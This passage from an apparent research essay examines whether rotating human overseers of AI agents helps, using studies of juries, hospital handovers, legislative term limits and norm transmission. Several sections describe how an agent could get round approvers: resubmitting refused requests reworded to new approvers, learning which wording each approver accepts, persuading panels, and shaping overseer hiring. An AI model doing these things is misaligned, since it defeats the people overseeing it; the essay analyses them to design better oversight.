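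The order of cases looked random for most juries, at least by type of offence, the defendant's sex and whether the charge carried the death penalty. After allowing for recorded differences between cases, Bindler and Hjalmarsson estimate that a guilty verdict raised the chance that the next verdict would also be guilty by 6.7% to 14.1%. The effect came from the most recent case and was clearest when consecutive cases were similar. It did not depend on the jurors' experience, so it does not look like cumulative influence.

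Earlier cases can also make jurors less likely to convict. Devine and colleagues describe a study by Kerr, Harmon and Graves of 40 close trials, in which juries were less likely to convict if their experienced members had previously seen a particularly strong prosecution case, probably because the current evidence looked weak by comparison. In a mock trial experiment by Nagao and Davis, people were less likely to convict in a rape case if they had already decided a vandalism case, and more likely to convict for vandalism if they had decided the rape case first.

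An overseer who judges a hundred AI outputs in a day is exposed to these effects from the second one onwards. Replacing her every two weeks would barely reduce them. Giving each person a single case would remove them, but an employer could get part of the benefit by reordering the queue to separate similar requests.

People who judge only one case have a different weakness. They have nothing to compare it to, so their decisions may be inconsistent from one case to the next, as Bindler and Hjalmarsson note, citing work by Sunstein and colleagues. A rater who sees only one chatbot answer has little idea what a score of seven out of ten should mean. Asking her which of two answers is better would avoid some of the problem.

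Even one short period of service can change people's attitude to the institution they serve. *Understanding the effects of jury service on jurors' trust in courts* (2024) summarises earlier research which found that jurors who deliberate come to view courts more favourably. A one-off overseer might also leave with a better opinion of the AI developer that invited her, which would matter if the developer wanted to invite her again.

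### Work that does not fit into short pieces

A jury hears the whole case, however long that takes. Oversight becomes much harder when the work outlasts the overseer's term. Ought, a research organisation, ran two experiments on this as part of its work on factored cognition, the idea that people or AI systems can solve a hard problem by splitting it into pieces that each make sense alone.

Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes the first, in which 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles in late 2018. Each had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before someone new took over. They spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four of them. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The time was spread unevenly, and 15 of the problems had at most five players. Goldhaber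 and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they think practised players might have done better.

The relay worked when the next step was clear. In a problem about prize strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the answer. One participant recalled that he could write a fast test for prime numbers in ten minutes because he did not need to understand the full problem. On other turns he opened a ten-page document, and in a few cases he spent all ten minutes reading it. With two hours, the same reading would have taken a twelfth of his time.

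The 41 players in the longest chain put in nearly seven hours of work between them and failed, leaving one wrong line of code in the program. A single programmer might also have missed it, but nobody in the chain had enough time to understand both the problem and the program. A fault in an AI agent could survive many brief reviews in the same way, particularly if each reviewer assumed that an earlier one had checked the fundamentals.

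Ought's other experiment (Ought, 2020) is closer to oversight because it concerned judging. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made claims about them that were very probably true or very probably false. The experts backed each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and rated how likely it was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

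People who saw the claim alone did no better than chance. When the full argument was divided among the judges, the best settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and two other settings it reported were right only 55% and 59% of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Checking one claim about a review of roughly a page took about 32 judgments.

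Under a more ordinary setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. The facts that ruled out high school were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could include them all. Someone who had read the whole page would probably have seen at once that the claim was false.

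The rule that every step must pass also works badly for long arguments. If judges pass a sound step 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they pass a sound argument of five steps 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and one of a hundred steps 0.6% of the time. Using more judges for each step would help. Tolerating a few failed steps would reject fewer sound arguments, but it would also let through an argument with one fatal flaw.

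### Which oversight tasks suit one-off service

One-off service suits questions where everything relevant fits in a file that a newcomer can read. Examples are which of two answers is better, whether a system was right to refuse a request, and whether an approver or a user is right about a blocked action. It also suits debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. As Ought notes, the judge usually sees the whole debate, so she is less likely to miss something relevant than Ought's judges, who each see only part of a problem.

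One-off oversight is poorly suited to following an agent for weeks. Suppose a purchasing agent adds a supplier one week, raises its credit limit the next, and pays it for a large invoice the week after. Three one-off approvers might each see a routine request, while someone who had watched throughout would ask who the supplier was. A full log would in principle let a newcomer see the connection, but she would need to know which of several thousand entries to read. Whoever picked the entries for her would have much of the influence that one-off service was supposed to remove.

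A permanent overseer backed by occasional outside reviewers could cover both kinds of work, much as courts combine permanent judges and clerks with temporary jurors. The permanent overseer should not be the only one choosing cases for review, since she may no longer recognise which ones need a second opinion.

A short term doesn't protect overseers from an argument that works at once, and a persuasive AI system may need only fifteen minutes to convince someone. Courts rely instead on an opponent who can reply and on several jurors deciding together. Having several jurors helps only if the argument is more likely to fail than succeed with each one. If it has a 30% chance of misleading each member of a five-person panel, independently of the others, it misleads a majority 16% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it misleads a majority 68% of the time, so the panel does worse than one person would,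 and a larger panel would do worse still. In that case, the panel needs someone who can show it where the argument goes wrong.

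## What is lost when experienced overseers leave

Courts can send jurors home after a single trial because the judge, clerks and lawyers stay and know how trials work. An organisation that rotates its AI overseers may have nobody who stays on with similar knowledge. If only two or three people understand how its AI system behaves, a term limit will remove them one after another.

### Skill, knowledge of the system, and relationships

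Suppose an approver at a company has watched the same purchasing agent for two years. She has general skills, such as reading an agent's plan quickly and recognising an odd contract. She also knows this agent's weaknesses, including that it miscounts when a supplier quotes prices in two currencies. And she has working relationships with colleagues who can act on a warning. If the agent starts placing duplicate orders on a Friday evening, she knows which engineer can cut off its access, and he knows that she doesn't call without a reason.

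If she moves to another of the company's agents, the company keeps her general skill and most of her relationships, and loses only her knowledge of the purchasing agent. If she resigns, it loses all three. A successor with the same training replaces the general skill at once and can probably learn the agent's weaknesses within a few months. The engineer's confidence may take longer, because he will want to see the successor be right a few times before he shuts down a working system on the successor's word.

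Hospitals have studied a loss like the one that weakens auditors' work in their first year with a new client, and they can count the resulting deaths and errors.

### Hospital patients whose doctors change

Trainee doctors in US teaching hospitals typically change wards every month and hand their patients over to another trainee. The new doctor has similar training, so the main loss is knowledge of the particular patients. Similarly, when an overseer moves from one AI system to another, the main loss is knowledge of the first system.

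*Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) examined 230,701 discharges from ten Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2008 and 2014. Patients counted as affected if their doctor changed during their stay and they died or went home within the next seven days. Only the intern, a first-year doctor, changed in about 26,000 cases, only the more senior resident changed in about as many, and both changed in 11,517. Across all patients, 2.18% died in hospital and 14.43% died within 90 days.

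After adjustment for age, other illnesses, length of stay and several other differences, hospital deaths were higher among patients whose intern had changed, whether or not the resident changed too. They were not significantly higher when only the resident changed. Deaths within 30 and 90 days were higher in every group with a change of intern, resident or both.

The affected patients may have been sicker to begin with. If doctors change every four weeks, a patient who stays two days has about a 7% chance of being in the affected group, while one who stays a week has a 25% chance. Sicker patients tend to stay longer, and statistical adjustment rarely accounts for everything a doctor can see at the bedside.

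Because the main comparison may exaggerate the harm, Denson and colleagues also ran a stricter one. They compared patients admitted in the two days before a change with patients admitted on the same two days two weeks later. These groups differ only in their date of admission, so they should be about equally ill. The researchers found no significant difference in deaths. But a doctor who admitted a patient yesterday knows little about him that isn't in the notes, so this comparison could easily miss harm to patients whose doctors had known them for weeks.

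The gap in hospital deaths between patients whose doctors changed and other patients widened after new rules limited trainees' working hours in 2011. Relative to other patients, the odds of dying rose by 11% for those whose intern alone changed and by 17% for those who changed both doctors. Shorter hours mean more handovers between shifts, so some patients may have lost their regular doctor and then seen several unfamiliar ones in the same week.

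Interns usually do most of a patient's daily care, which may explain why their departure seemed to matter more. When the researchers first presented their results, Denson guessed that a new doctor without complete information about the patient might make mistakes with medication or discharge, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Monthly resident handoff of patients may increase risk of dying* (2016). He added that nobody knew the root cause.

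Later work is more reassuring about deaths. *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* covered more than 95,000 patients over nine years and found no link between a change of resident and death or transfer to critical care within a week. Patients did stay 0.13 to 0.20 days longer, which adds up to between 330 and 500 extra days of care a year for the roughly 2,500 patients affected at the four hospitals. Incoming doctors may hesitate to send home someone they have just met. Scans and specialist advice may also take longer because many trainees switch on the same day. An employer that replaced its approvers and its engineers in the same week could expect similar delays.

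A loss of general skill should be easier to see when the newcomers are also less experienced. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* examined French intensive care units, where residents rotate twice a year. It found that deaths in the first month of a rotation did not rise overall, but did rise among less severely ill patients. Senior doctors may have watched the sickest patients closely and left the others to the new residents. If so, employers should worry about the routine requests they give new approvers to practise on.

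These results apply to AI oversight with some adjustment. Most of the research on handovers concerns trainees, as *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* notes, and experienced overseers might cope better. An AI agent's log can be more complete than a patient's notes, but a patient can tell the new doctor that something feels wrong.

### What a structured handover recovered

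Hospitals have also tested whether better handovers prevent errors. The best-known programme, I-PASS, is named after a checklist that covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, plans for what might go wrong, and a synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. The programme also includes training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied 10,740 admissions across nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, introduced the I-PASS handoff programme over the next six, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year.

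| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handovers took no longer than before. The changes in unpreventable harm and medication errors could be due to chance. Medication errors made up about half of the original total, so a large part of the problem hardly changed.

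The study had no comparison group of hospitals without I-PASS, so something else might have reduced errors over the same period. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS had started, although the two physicians who classified each error did not. I-PASS is still a likely cause, because the hospitals started it at different times and unpreventable harm stayed about the same, as one would expect if better communication was responsible. But error rates fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, even though handovers improved at all of them.

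A better handover document does not guarantee better results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 electronic handovers and found lasting improvement in eight of nine elements after 18 months, but no significant change in readmissions. Serious complications may have been too rare for the study to detect an effect.

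Both studies also examined conditions quite different from rotation. Hospitals use I-PASS mostly between shifts, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. A doctor who forgets to mention something in the evening can often correct it in the morning, but a doctor who finishes a rotation moves on for good. Some hospitals use a "warm handoff" at the end of a rotation, which usually means that the old and new doctors meet the patient together. In *End of Resident Rotation May Be Risky Time For Hospitalized Patients*, an interview on the Denson study, the interviewee said that warm handoffs are unlikely to do harm but that their effect on patients still needs study.

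### Power moves to whoever stays

Some parties gain from facing a series of newcomers, though a patient gains no power over his doctors when they change. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, described how this works in court. Someone injured in a car accident is a "one-shotter", who may never sue again. The insurance company is a "repeat player", which fights many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and can pursue its long-run interests.

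The insurer knows what to expect, has specialists ready and can write the standard contract before any dispute arises. Repeat players also get to know the court's staff. In one small claims court that Galanter cites, the clerk seemed more receptive to a creditor's version of events than the debtor's because he knew the creditor and had never met the debtor.

Repeat players can also influence the rules. An insurer can settle the cases that might produce an unfavourable ruling and fight the ones it expects to win. The injured person wants compensation more than a good precedent, so she takes the settlement. Over the years the rulings come to favour the insurer, even though each claimant may have made a sensible choice.

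Galanter offered all this as conjecture. *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* describes the advantage of repeat players as among the most consistent findings in research on law and society. But repeat players are also usually richer, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from permanence. One-shotters have an advantage too, because they can fight as hard as they like without fearing reprisal in the next case.

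US state legislatures are a closer parallel to AI oversight, since their members supervise a permanent bureaucracy. Twenty-one states adopted term limits for legislators in the early 1990s. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. Term limits had hardly changed what sort of people won office. Legislators who faced them were less beholden to voters in their own districts and paid more attention to other concerns. Governors and the bureaucracy had gained influence over legislation, while party leaders and committee chairs had lost it.

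Three of these researchers, Carey, Niemi and Powell, wrote in an earlier book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, that power may also have moved to the legislature's own staff. In *On the Outside Looking In*, lobbyists in five states similarly described influence moving from the legislature to the governor, the agencies and interest groups.

These are mostly the opinions of people with a stake in the answer, and the states that chose term limits may already have differed from the rest. There is also some evidence from what legislatures did. After term limits took effect in California, committees screened out fewer bills and the legislature became less likely to alter the governor's budget, according to the Public Policy Institute of California.

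The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, supports term limits. It argues that newcomers ask bureaucrats tougher questions and that lobbyists can no longer rely on old friendships with senior members. This may well be true, and one would hope for the same from a new overseer, but a newcomer can ask a tough question and still be unable to tell whether the answer is any good. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* cites this lack of knowledge as a reason legislators lost power to the executive.

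### The AI system as the permanent party

When overseers rotate and an AI system keeps its records of them, the system becomes the more experienced party, like the insurer or the bureaucracy. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests each working day and the company replaces its only approver every three months. Each approver sees about 6,000 requests. After five years, the agent has records of about 120,000 requests to 20 approvers, including which wording each of them accepted. Rotation has kept each approver's exposure short, but the agent may have more information about the approvers than they collectively have about it.

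This can matter even if the system has no hostile plan, because training on past approvals can favour whatever persuaded earlier approvers. The developer also remains when approvers leave. It designs the screen where approvers read requests and has seen how thousands of other customers use it, while a new approver has seen only her own queue.

An agent might withdraw a request when an approver questions it, then submit it again in slightly different words. If each approver independently has an 80% chance of refusing an unsafe request, an agent that tries five approvers has a 67% chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.8⁵). A single approver would probably remember the request and refuse again. Random assignment of requests helps to prevent close relationships between agents and approvers, but it makes this problem worse unless all approvers can see earlier refusals and withdrawals.

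An employer can do much to reduce this imbalance because, unlike a litigant, it controls much of the other side's memory. It could keep a full history for the overseers and, at each rotation, clear whatever the agent has stored about them. This would not undo what a developer had already trained into the model, but it would at least prevent the agent from using stored notes to adapt to one company's overseers.

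Galanter also thought that the weaker side could organise and become a repeat player. For overseers, this could mean a permanent office that keeps records of past cases, sets the rules for approval and negotiates with the developer, while the people who read the agent's output rotate. As in the legislatures, some power would move to the permanent staff. This is less worrying if they have little daily contact with the AI system.

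### Knowledge that expires when the model changes

A reasonable reply is that knowledge of a particular AI model does not last long anyway. According to 2026 figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 17 models in succession held the top score on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4, which came before them, had led for 352 days.

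An overseer's work changes less often than these figures suggest. Few organisations switch supplier whenever another company's model takes the lead, and Epoch AI counts a new leader even when the difference is within the margin of error. A single developer's releases are a better guide. Epoch AI's data list four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus between November 2025 and May 2026, at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days. A company that always moved to the newest version would have changed models three times in about six months. An approver there who took a month to learn each new version would have spent about half that time learning.

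How much experience is worth under these conditions depends on how much of it carries over. Suppose an overseer learns one unit from each model and keeps a fraction *s* of her knowledge at every change. After *n* models she has

*K* = (1 − *sⁿ*) / (1 − *s*)

If she keeps 20%, she has 1.25 units after ten models, hardly more than someone who has worked with one. If she keeps 80%, she has about 4.5 units, and replacing her is a serious loss. An employer could roughly estimate *s* by planting errors during a new model's first week and comparing how many experienced overseers and newcomers catch.

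The fraction is probably high for knowledge of the work and the workplace, and low for knowledge of one model's quirks.

| What the overseer knows | When the model changes | When she leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The subject, such as what a normal invoice looks like | Keeps its value | A trained successor brings her own |
| The workplace, such as which files no one could restore | Keeps its value until the workplace changes | Lost unless she wrote it down |
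| Past incidents and the reasons for current rules | Mostly keeps its value | The facts survive in good records, the reasons often do not |
| Which tasks this model gets wrong | Loses much of its value, though related models may share faults | Lost, and soon out of date in any case |
| Who can stop the system, and how to persuade them | Keeps its value | The successor has to build her own relationships |

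The reply therefore holds for some of what an overseer knows. It is weakest for relationships and knowledge of the workplace, which would still be useful after ten changes of model. It does support rotating overseers when the model changes. But if both change at once and errors suddenly double, nobody will have enough experience to tell whether the new model or the new overseer is responsible.

When a new model replaces an old one, an overseer may also keep trusting it because of the old model's record. An approver who has seen 5,000 correct outputs from the old version may continue to skim, even though the new version has no record yet. She would need to start checking closely again, which her successor would probably do without being told.

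### Overlap, records and advisers

Overlapping terms keep some experience in the team at all times. If four overseers each serve two years and all leave on the same day, the team's average tenure falls from 24 months to zero. If one leaves every six months instead, the average falls from 15 months to nine each time one is replaced. Newcomers then have colleagues who know the system, and the engineers still deal with people they trust. The benefit may be limited, however. In the study of changeover days, separating the dates on which residents and senior doctors changed did not significantly shorten the extra time patients spent in hospital.

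The departing overseer can also work beside her successor for a while. This is the best chance to pass on things she would never think to write down, and to introduce the successor to the engineer who can stop the agent. Four weeks of double staffing in a one-year term adds about 8% to the cost of the post. She may also pass on her own view of the system, which is a risk with written handovers too.

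Written records take less effort and preserve facts well. The I-PASS format for medical handoffs adapts easily. The departing overseer would record how serious the open problems are, what the agent is doing now, which actions are unfinished, and what could go wrong and how to respond. The successor would then repeat the main points back, which quickly exposes misunderstandings. Records should include refused and withdrawn requests, with the reasons, because a log of approvals alone would omit the most useful cases. No document will give the successor the engineer's trust, or fully convey the departing overseer's sense that something about the agent has changed.

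A former overseer who stays available as an adviser can explain why a rule exists, recognise an old problem in a new form, or tell the engineer that her successor's warning deserves attention. Her advice about the workplace will stay useful for longer than her advice about the model, because her knowledge of the model will quickly go out of date once she stops working with it. She may also defend her own past decisions, and a successor who consults her about every difficult case has not really replaced her. An employer could limit these problems by having the successor record her own judgement before asking for advice, and by ending the adviser's role after a few months.

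## Drift that replacements share or inherit

An overseer who spends four weeks working beside her successor passes on what she knows about the AI system, and may also pass on ways the system has changed her judgement. Psychologists studied a similar process by introducing a false belief into small groups and then replacing the members one at a time. The belief faded, but in some groups it outlasted everyone who had heard it from the original source. Replacement overseers may also have picked up the same influence elsewhere before they start.

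### A false estimate that outlived its source

The experiments use an illusion in which a small stationary light seems to move in a completely dark room. People disagree about how far it seems to move, and since nobody can measure this, they rely heavily on each other's estimates.

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used the illusion to find out how long a false belief would survive without the people who introduced it. MacNeil and Sherif describe the strongest version of the experiment in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. Three confederates, secretly working for the experimenters, sat with one ordinary participant, and all four estimated the movement aloud. People who judged without confederates gave an average of about 4 inches, but the confederates said 15 or 16. After each round, or "generation", an ordinary participant replaced one confederate. From the fourth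 generation on, the group contained only ordinary participants, who unknowingly taught the exaggerated estimate to each newcomer.

The estimates fell quickly towards 4 inches, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought this version might create a tradition that would not visibly weaken. Using more confederates made little clear difference. Traces of the false norm remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate had left, according to *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008). Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decline to small corrections that added up, as each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the people he learned from.

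MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the norm had collapsed because it was so extreme. They repeated the experiment with groups of four high-school boys, each of whom made 30 judgements per generation. The confederates gave mildly exaggerated estimates of 9 to 15 inches in some groups and extreme estimates of 15 to 21 inches in others. Groups without confederates settled at 4 to 5 inches. The table shows what happened after all the confederates had left.

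| Generation without confederates | Mild norm: average estimate | Mild norm: judgements still in the false range | Extreme norm: average estimate | Extreme norm: judgements still in the false range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 11.2 inches | 91% | 15.9 inches | 63% |
| Second | 10.6 inches | 83% | 13.1 inches | 28% |
| Fourth | 9.9 inches | 72% | 8.2 inches | 5% |
| Sixth | 8.2 inches | 37% | 7.0 inches | 1% |
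| Eighth | 7.3 inches | 27% | 6.5 inches | 2% |

By the fourth generation, the groups that started with the milder exaggeration were further from the normal estimate than the groups that started with the extreme one. In the mild groups, 72% of judgements still fell in the false range. If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody making those judgements had ever heard a confederate speak. An AI system that makes its overseers slightly too lenient may therefore have a more lasting effect than one that makes them absurdly lenient, which newcomers would soon notice.

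These groups resemble a team of four overseers with staggered terms. If one overseer left every six months, the team would reach the eighth generation three and a half years after the last original member had gone. This is only a rough guide to how long inherited influence could last, because the researchers ran just two groups for each norm, a generation lasted minutes rather than months, and the boys were strangers with little at stake. MacNeil and Sherif point out that attitudes people care about, such as political ones, can persist much longer.

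Hood and Sherif (1962), in *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus*, give some reason to doubt that the newcomers repeated the group's estimate only out of politeness. In the original studies of the illusion, people who had judged with others kept to the group's range in later judgements. An overseer who inherits a lenient standard might likewise take it to her next team.

Inherited influence should be weaker where the evidence is clear. In Asch's experiments, people compared lines that were easy to tell apart, and confederates who all gave wrong answers swayed only about 37% of judgements. A new approver can see that an agent has ordered the same laptop twice. She has much less evidence when judging whether an agent's plan is "reasonable", so she is more likely to adopt whatever her colleagues mean by the word.

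### Habits that survive a handover

Some practices survive replacement better than others. In an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), each member of a three-man group named a number from 0 to 10 without communicating with the others, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The researchers taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced one member at a time for 11 generations. The groups taught a complicated procedure had switched to easier ones by the fourth generation. The groups taught an easy procedure kept it to the end, although several alternatives would have been just as easy.

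One approver might open every invoice before allowing a payment, while her colleague reads only the AI agent's summary. Newcomers may learn both habits, but reading only the summary is probably more likely to last because it takes less effort. After repeated rotation, approvers could stop opening the invoices altogether. The number game does not test this directly, because its easy procedures worked as well as the complicated ones. An approver who skipped the invoices might start checking them after approving a false one, but she would have little reason to change if false invoices were rarely discovered.

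How an organisation presents the work can also affect what newcomers inherit. Zucker (1977) repeated the experiment with the light but asked participants to think of the group as something like an office, where people come and go while the work continues. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) explains that this made them pass on the false norm more faithfully. A permanent oversight office with its own manual and job titles may therefore be good at preserving both sound rules and bad habits.

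Advice seems to pass on conventions more effectively than records do. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher (2003) in which successive pairs of players chose between two options. A pair earned something only if both players chose the same option, though each preferred a different one. Some pairs received advice from the previous pair, with reasons, while others saw only a history of earlier choices and payments. The advice produced long-lasting conventions, while pairs who saw only the history kept changing their choices. An employer worried about inherited influence could therefore give a new overseer the logs without her predecessor's advice. But she would then miss the reasons behind the good conventions, so delaying the advice is probably better than withholding it.

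A successor can pick up attitudes that nobody states. Kashima describes an experiment in which pairs of people gathered fruit on an imaginary planet. One partner had learned which fruits to collect and which to discard, and had developed positive or negative feelings about them. The other had instructions for only some of the fruits, but could acquire similar attitudes by working alongside the trained partner. A successor who watches an experienced overseer approve one agent's requests with little checking may also come to like that agent before she has any evidence of her own.

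Written warnings can also change as people retell them. When people in a chain each recall a story for the next person, the story loses detail and moves closer to what they already believe. In one of Kashima's experiments, facts that contradicted gender stereotypes survived the first couple of retellings, but facts that fitted the stereotypes were more likely to last. Similarly, overseers who believe an agent is reliable might pass on its successes and gradually drop its failures. They can avoid much of this by copying the original incident report instead of summarising the last person's summary.

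Retelling can also create rules. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports experiments with chains of four generations. The first stories described a practical danger, such as purple berries that poison yellow creatures called Glerks, and the researchers found evidence that new norms can emerge simply as people pass such stories on. An overseer might note that an agent once broke a payroll file on the last day of the month. Three successors later, the team may have a firm rule against month-end changes, without remembering the fault or knowing that the developer has fixed it. An overly strict rule like this would be harmless, but a note that one type of request has been safe so far could become a rule that nobody needs to check it.

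### A source of influence that stays

The false estimates in these experiments faded after the confederates left. When overseers rotate, the AI system that influenced them usually stays, so the closest laboratory equivalent would be a group in which one confederate never leaves.

MacNeil and Sherif's results suggest what might happen. While one confederate remained, the newest member's judgements fell within the false range 95% of the time in the mild groups and 69% in the extreme ones. By the eighth generation without confederates, the figures had dropped to 25% and zero. The researchers did not keep a confederate in place for all 11 generations. When only one remained, the two other members had already learned the norm, so the results cannot show how much of the effect came from him. Still, an employer cannot count on inherited influence fading if the system renews it every day.

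New overseers may also lack the pull that brought estimates in the dark room back towards normal. Each newcomer there saw a movement of about 4 inches, which drew him away from what the group told him. A new overseer gets a similar pull only if she sees evidence that conflicts with the team's view. She may see very little of it if she reads the agent's own account of each action and nobody tells her which approvals later caused trouble. Showing new overseers the results of past decisions, including the bad ones, could do as much to stop inherited influence as shortening their terms.

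Replacing the model together with the overseer would remove the source of drift only if the new model influenced overseers differently. It could also make a newcomer more dependent on her colleagues. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, people chose which of two crops to plant and could see what others had chosen. Many ignored the others' choices, but those who copied followed the majority only when the better crop had changed. A new approver may likewise look to colleagues when a new model arrives, even though the colleagues' experience is with the old model.

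### Replacements who have already changed

A replacement overseer may start with the same changes in judgement as her predecessor, even if the two never meet. AI can influence both of them when they use it at home, read text that others wrote with it, or study guidelines that an employer drafted with its help.

A term limit for approvers would not count the hours they spent using the AI model before they took the job. Suppose a candidate has used a company's model for an hour a day over the past two years, or about 730 hours. An approver who works with the model for six hours a day would take roughly six months to reach that total. If the company has a six-month term limit, the candidate may start the job with as much exposure as the limit allows. Hours are a crude measure of influence, since planning holidays with a chatbot may have very little effect on her judgement of an agent's file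 deletions.

A five-session trial by Akbulut and colleagues showed that ordinary use can change people's views of AI within days. They also cite work in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It is therefore unsafe to assume that AI has not yet influenced a newly hired overseer, although neither finding shows that people influenced in this way would miss an AI system's errors.

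It is much harder to show that AI has changed the judgement of a whole population. Li and colleagues argue that even small effects could matter if they persist across enough people, but they do not measure such a shift. They also point out that observing a change over time does not establish what caused it. If overseers across a country become more trusting of AI over two years, the systems may have influenced them, or may have become more trustworthy.

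Earlier attempts to track changes in language show how uncertain such trends can be. Using a collection of more than five million digitised books, researchers found that words such as "independent" and "unique" became more common in American English between 1960 and 2008, which suggests growing individualism. But Kashima notes that phrases associated with collectivism also became more common, and that "we" declined until the 1980s and then recovered. Researchers who examined the same surveys of American students disagreed about whether young people's opinion of themselves had risen. They chose different questions and differed on how large a change had to be to matter.

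If the words that chatbots favour became more common in published text, that might show only that more people publish AI-assisted writing, not that they think differently. Recordings of unscripted speech would be better evidence, but even there, people could adopt a chatbot's vocabulary without adopting its view of which actions are safe.

The evidence is better that people who live at the same time come to resemble each other without direct contact. In one study that Kashima describes, a researcher compared each child's values with those of two parents and another child, chosen at random from the other families in the study. The combined values of these three people predicted the child's values as well as his mother's did, and better than his father's. The researcher called this the effect of the Zeitgeist, or spirit of the times. The method cannot identify where the shared values came from,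 but the result shows why hiring a stranger does not guarantee an independent view.

To test whether AI causes such a change, an employer could introduce a system to its offices in random order. Staff in every office would judge the same cases before the first office received the system and again before the last one did. News coverage and the general mood would affect all the offices, so they could not easily explain a larger change in those that already had the system. The comparison would miss the influence of AI that people in every office already used at home, so it would probably underestimate AI's total effect.

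Rotation can spread a local habit through an organisation. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Rose and Felton (1955), who asked groups to interpret ink blots and moved some participants between groups. Groups that kept the same members came up with more new interpretations than groups that exchanged members. Newcomers could repeat interpretations they had given in their previous group, while people in closed groups had to think of new ones. Ink blots have no right answer, so the result may not hold for finding faults. But a company that moves its approvers around its own departments may spread one department's leniency to all of them, and after a few years it would have no unaffected department left for comparison.

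### Selection of successors

The way an employer selects new overseers can make drift worse even if many candidates are careful. Suppose a company tests applicants on 50 past requests and counts how often they agree with the current team. Unknown to the company, the team wrongly approved 10 of the requests. An applicant who judges all 50 correctly agrees with the team on only 40, so they score 80% and lose the job to someone who makes the same 10 mistakes as the team and scores 100%.

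Managers may do something similar without a test. They often want approvers who clear requests quickly and don't argue with the engineers, and a person who trusts the system will find both easier. People who distrust AI are also less likely to apply for a job that involves working with it all day. Kashima notes that people are more likely to copy those who are successful or prestigious, so if the company promotes its fastest approver, new hires will probably imitate her.

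An AI system could also influence the choice of overseer if the employer uses it to rank applications or score written answers. A model that gives higher marks to reasoning like its own would favour applicants who already judge the cases as it does, even if it was not aiming for a lenient overseer. If the successful applicant will oversee that same model, the employer has in effect let the model help select its own overseer.

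The employer has some fairly simple remedies. It can keep the system out of the hiring process, test applicants on cases whose correct answers do not depend on the team's opinion, and choose by lot among everyone who passes, much as courts draw jurors. A lottery would stop managers from favouring agreeable people among the qualified applicants, but it could not remove a bias that most qualified applicants share.

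### Why agreement proves little

If a new overseer reaches the same verdicts as the person she replaced, an employer cannot conclude from this that neither has drifted. They might agree because the successor inherited her predecessor's standard, because both changed through ordinary use of AI, or because the company hired her for agreeing with her predecessor. Disagreement is more informative, though it does not show which of them is right.

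A small calculation makes the difficulty clearer. Let *O* be the number of requests out of 100 that serving overseers question, *R* the number that their replacements question, and *B* the number that equally competent people would question if AI had not influenced them. The serving overseers' total drift is then

*B* − *O* = (*B* − *R*) + (*R* − *O*)

Suppose *B* is 20, *R* is 11 and *O* is 8. Replacing the overseers raises the number of questioned requests from 8 to 11, which corrects 3 of the 12 points of drift. The other 9 remain because the replacements share them. An employer who compares only old and new overseers can detect the 3 points but not the 9. If *R* and *O* were both 8, the comparison would suggest that there was no drift.

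The employer needs a reference outside the rotation to find the missing part. MacNeil and Sherif knew their groups were exaggerating because they had also run groups without confederates. A boy who joined in the fourth generation had no such comparison and heard three other people roughly agree with him.

People can agree on a wrong answer even when nobody has misled them. The groups without confederates gave steady estimates through eight generations, but the light never moved, so the correct answer was zero. Overseers with no experience of AI would help the employer measure *B*, but to establish the right verdicts, the employer needs facts that do not depend on any overseer's impression.

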